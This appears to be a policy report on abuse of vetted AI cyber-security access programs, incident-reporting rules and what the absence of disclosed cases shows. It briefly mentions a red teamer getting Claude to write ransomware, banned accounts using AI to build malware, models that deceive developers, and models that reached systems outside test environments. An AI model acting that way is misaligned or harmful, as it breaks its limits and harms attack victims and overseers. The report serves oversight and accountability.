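*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move from one compromised machine to another.

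The study cannot show whether CVP participants abuse their access, because it covers a period that ended before Anthropic announced the program in April. It also includes only banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about, so the percentages do not describe all abusers or all security users.

The results are still useful for judging the problem reviewers face. Developing exploits and hiding tools from detection software were common among the banned accounts, but both can be part of an authorized test. The number of methods an attacker used was also a poor guide to risk. The November 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 even though it used about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in how far the attackers had automated the operation. A reviewer who counts suspicious techniques could therefore flag an honest red team and overlook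 a more dangerous user.

#### What is known about OpenAI and the newer tiers

There is less evidence about OpenAI's participants. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) introduced a set of case studies on 25 February, more than five months before the Blue and Red tiers existed. According to the introduction, attackers often combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. The introduction does not mention vetted users. It is not known whether anyone has abused Daybreak.

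The same is true of Anthropic's current tiers. The September report ends with activity from August, before Red Team Access and Specialized Access existed.

In April, the red teamer Helton got Claude to write ransomware, which is the closest public example of a vetted user breaking the rules. Helton openly reported it as a failure of the safeguards, and it is not evidence of an attack.

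## Who must be told of abuse, and what the lack of disclosed cases shows

No public rule clearly requires OpenAI or Anthropic to announce that a vetted participant has abused its access. European rules would probably require a report to a regulator, but that report need not become public. The lack of disclosed cases is therefore weak evidence that participants have behaved well.

### One break-in under four sets of rules

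Suppose a tester at a security firm uses the firm's vetted access to an AI model one weekend to break into a logistics company that never agreed to a test. The tester directs the model throughout, copies 40,000 customer records and tries to sell them. The break-in costs the company $5 million and injures nobody. On Monday the model's developer finds the exploit requests in its logs and bans the tester.

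The table shows how four texts apply to this case: the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

| | Trigger | Does the break-in qualify? | Recipient | Deadline | Does the report become public? |
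|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | No | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No; anonymized annual summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | No | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No; anonymized annual summary from 2028 |
| EU code | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | No duty to publish it |
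| White House Accord | None for incidents | No | A committee of the company's own board | None for incidents | No duty to publish it |

#### California and New York

Both state laws put the reporting duty on the company that trained the model, so the security firm has no duty under either. Under both laws, a break-in can qualify as a critical safety incident if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This one, at $5 million, is far too small. New York also excludes losses in the value of shares, so a fall in the victim's stock price would not count toward the threshold.

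The break-in fails another test, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and here the tester was giving the instructions. A billion-dollar attack might therefore be reportable if the tester left an AI agent running unsupervised, but not if the tester directed each step. The remaining triggers don't cover a person misusing an approved account either. They concern stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developers.

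If an incident qualifies and someone's life is in imminent danger, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's ordinary 72-hour period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a full investigation. The New York attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue over a violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

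A proposed federal law would cover more incidents, but probably not this one. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) counts any unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. But a tester who sends prompts through an approved account does not access the weights. The bill's sponsor has since revised it, and Congress has not passed it.

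#### The EU code

The EU threshold is much lower. A developer that has signed the code must report when its model directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach, or when it has good reason to suspect that it did. The code does not define how serious a breach must be, but stealing 40,000 people's records to sell them would probably qualify. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline would be two days instead of five.

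The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the cause, including the prompts and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This analysis would probably reveal that the developer had loosened the safeguards for the offender, although the list of required contents does not include whether the offender was vetted.

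The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It is less clear whether they must report an incident if the victim has no connection with Europe, since the code's reporting measure does not address where the harm must occur.

#### The White House Accord

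President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor their models for risks such as hacking, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

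Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases most of the accord. In that account, the internal team and the auditors report to the board committee, and no one has a duty to report an incident to anyone outside the company.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could usefully examine whether monitoring catches abuse by vetted participants, but the company would not have to publish the findings.

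### Telling a regulator, the victim or the public

Of the four texts, only the EU code would probably oblige the developer to tell a regulator about the logistics company. Anthropic's July commitment to notify the US government of patterns of misuse might cover repeated abuse, but one tester's misuse over a weekend would hardly count as a pattern. US law does not generally require a company to report a customer's crime, although actively concealing a federal felony can be an offence.

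None of the four texts requires the developer to warn the victim. The EU report must identify the victim, but it goes to the authorities. Data protection laws may require the logistics company to notify its customers, but only after it has discovered the theft. That notice need not mention an AI model. On Monday morning, the developer may be the only honest party that knows about the break-in. It should warn the company that day, whatever it decides to publish, because the company could still change stolen passwords and shut the intruder out.

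The public is entitled to the least information. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized, combined information. Even if the break-in qualified as a reportable incident, someone reading California's first annual report could not identify the developer and might not learn that the offender had vetted access. Both states bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply without mentioning an ordinary break-in.

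A case can still become public through a criminal charge, a lawsuit, a whistleblower or a journalist, as the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview did. A member of the public can also report a suspected critical safety incident to either state's office, which may review it.

### Four explanations for the lack of cases

There may have been no abuse. Participants have given their names, know that the developer may monitor them, and can lose a valuable service. Criminals also have easier options, such as stolen keys or models with weaker safeguards.

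Abuse may have gone undetected. A tester can legitimately obtain an exploit for an authorized job, then use it elsewhere a week later, and the original request would not look suspicious.

The developer may have handled a case privately by closing the account and perhaps informing the police. Both sides would often prefer this, since the participant wants to protect its reputation and the developer wants to protect the program.

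Finally, the developer may have reported the abuse without mentioning that the offender was vetted, a possibility that Anthropic's September threat report leaves open.

These explanations can all be true of different cases. The September report is only modest evidence for the first, because Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases. A small theft by a tester with approved access might have been left out. But a serious attack by a vetted security firm would have been very notable, so its absence from the report is some evidence if Anthropic was willing to publish such a case.

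Developers sometimes publish embarrassing incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each disclosed cases where their own models reached systems outside a test environment. But outsiders could have discovered some of those incidents anyway, and a customer's misconduct is easier to deal with quietly.

### How much abuse could remain unknown

What a lack of disclosed cases shows depends on how reliably the developer detects and discloses abuse. Suppose a program has 200 participants, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion, and no disclosed cases. If each participant has a chance *p* of abusing its access during the period, and the developer detects and discloses every case, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^200. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. If *p* were higher, the chance of at least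 one disclosed case would be more than 95%.

Now suppose the developer detects half of the cases and discloses a fifth of those. Only one case in ten becomes public, so the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.1*p*)^200, and the upper bound rises to about 15%. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented.

| Cases detected | Detected cases disclosed | Cases that become public | Upper bound on the abuse rate |
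|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 59% |

A bound of 15% means that the lack of public cases cannot rule out a rate of abuse that high. It does not mean that 30 of the 200 participants are probably abusive, and the true number could be zero. A larger program would provide better evidence. With 2,000 participants and one case in ten becoming public, the bound would return to about 1.5%.

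The calculation assumes that:

- every participant has the same chance of abusing its access, and one participant's conduct does not affect another's
- every case has the same chance of detection and disclosure, independently of the others
- enough time has passed for the developer to investigate and publish
- the 200 participants are typical of the wider group to which the rate applies.

If the developer detects and discloses every case, the lack of disclosed cases means that none of the existing 200 organizations has abused its access. The bound is still 1.5% rather than zero because, under the last assumption, it applies to similar organizations that might join later. If only one case in ten becomes public, 28 of the existing 200 could have abused their access and there would still be about a 5% chance of no public case.

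The assumption about disclosure is the least realistic, because a company tends to have one policy for all its cases. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the developer never discloses abuse and a 20% chance that it always does. On average, it still discloses a fifth of the cases it detects. But even if every participant were abusive, there would be at least an 80% chance that no cases were disclosed, so the lack of disclosed cases would not rule out any abuse rate at the 95% level. A public promise to disclose confirmed cases would therefore be valuable even before there was anything to report.

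The rate is also per organization, so a firm with 75 approved testers counts once whether one of them breaks the rules or all of them do.

### Figures that would settle more

A developer could publish useful totals every six months without naming anyone.

| Figure | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Participants and approved users, by tier | How many people could have abused each level of access |
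| Flags and completed human reviews | How much suspicious activity the developer examines, and how many flags are false |
| Suspensions, by ground | How many involved misuse instead of a missing security control or too many seats |
| Appeals received and upheld | How often the developer suspended someone wrongly |
| Cases referred to the police | How many looked criminal to the developer |

The public program pages for Daybreak and the CVP do not contain these figures, and it is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer publishes them elsewhere. Anthropic's totals for banned accounts and successful appeals cover all its users combined. The introduction to OpenAI's February threat report contains no enforcement totals.

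The figures in the table would still leave out undetected abuse. To measure that, a developer could have staff imitate dishonest participants using approved test accounts and count how often its monitoring detects them. The external auditors due under the White House Accord could run such tests, so that the developer was not evaluating its own monitoring.

For example, a developer might report 400 participants, 90 flags, 90 completed reviews, one confirmed case of misuse and no successful appeals, and add that monitoring caught 16 of 20 staged attempts. Readers could then work out that about 0.25% of participants had been caught abusing their access, and that the true rate of abuse was perhaps a little higher. One case is too few for a precise rate, and staged attempts may be easier to catch than real ones, but these figures would be far more informative than no disclosure.

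### Reasons to withhold the figures

Developers have a good reason to keep detection methods secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold totals. The number of suspensions in a six-month period does not reveal which prompts led to them, and a developer could delay publishing it until its investigations end.

Published counts can reveal which organization lost access when only a few have it. If eight organizations have Specialized Access and one loses it, clients and competitors may guess which one, even if it did nothing wrong. The developer could combine the figures for several tiers or report "fewer than five". It could also count a case as misuse only after a review and any appeal, to protect organizations still contesting an accusation.

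Publication might also discourage participants from reporting their own employees. A security firm that expects its report to OpenAI to become news has a reason to withhold it, even though its contract requires it to report. Publishing anonymous totals instead reduces this risk, and California and New York have chosen the same approach for more serious incidents.

The most difficult objection is that the figures could make the more careful developer look worse. A company that reviews every flag might report six cases, while one that barely looks reports none. Publishing the number of reviews and the results of staged tests alongside the cases would help readers see the difference, but only if both companies counted in the same way. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could adopt common definitions at those meetings and have their auditors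 check the totals.
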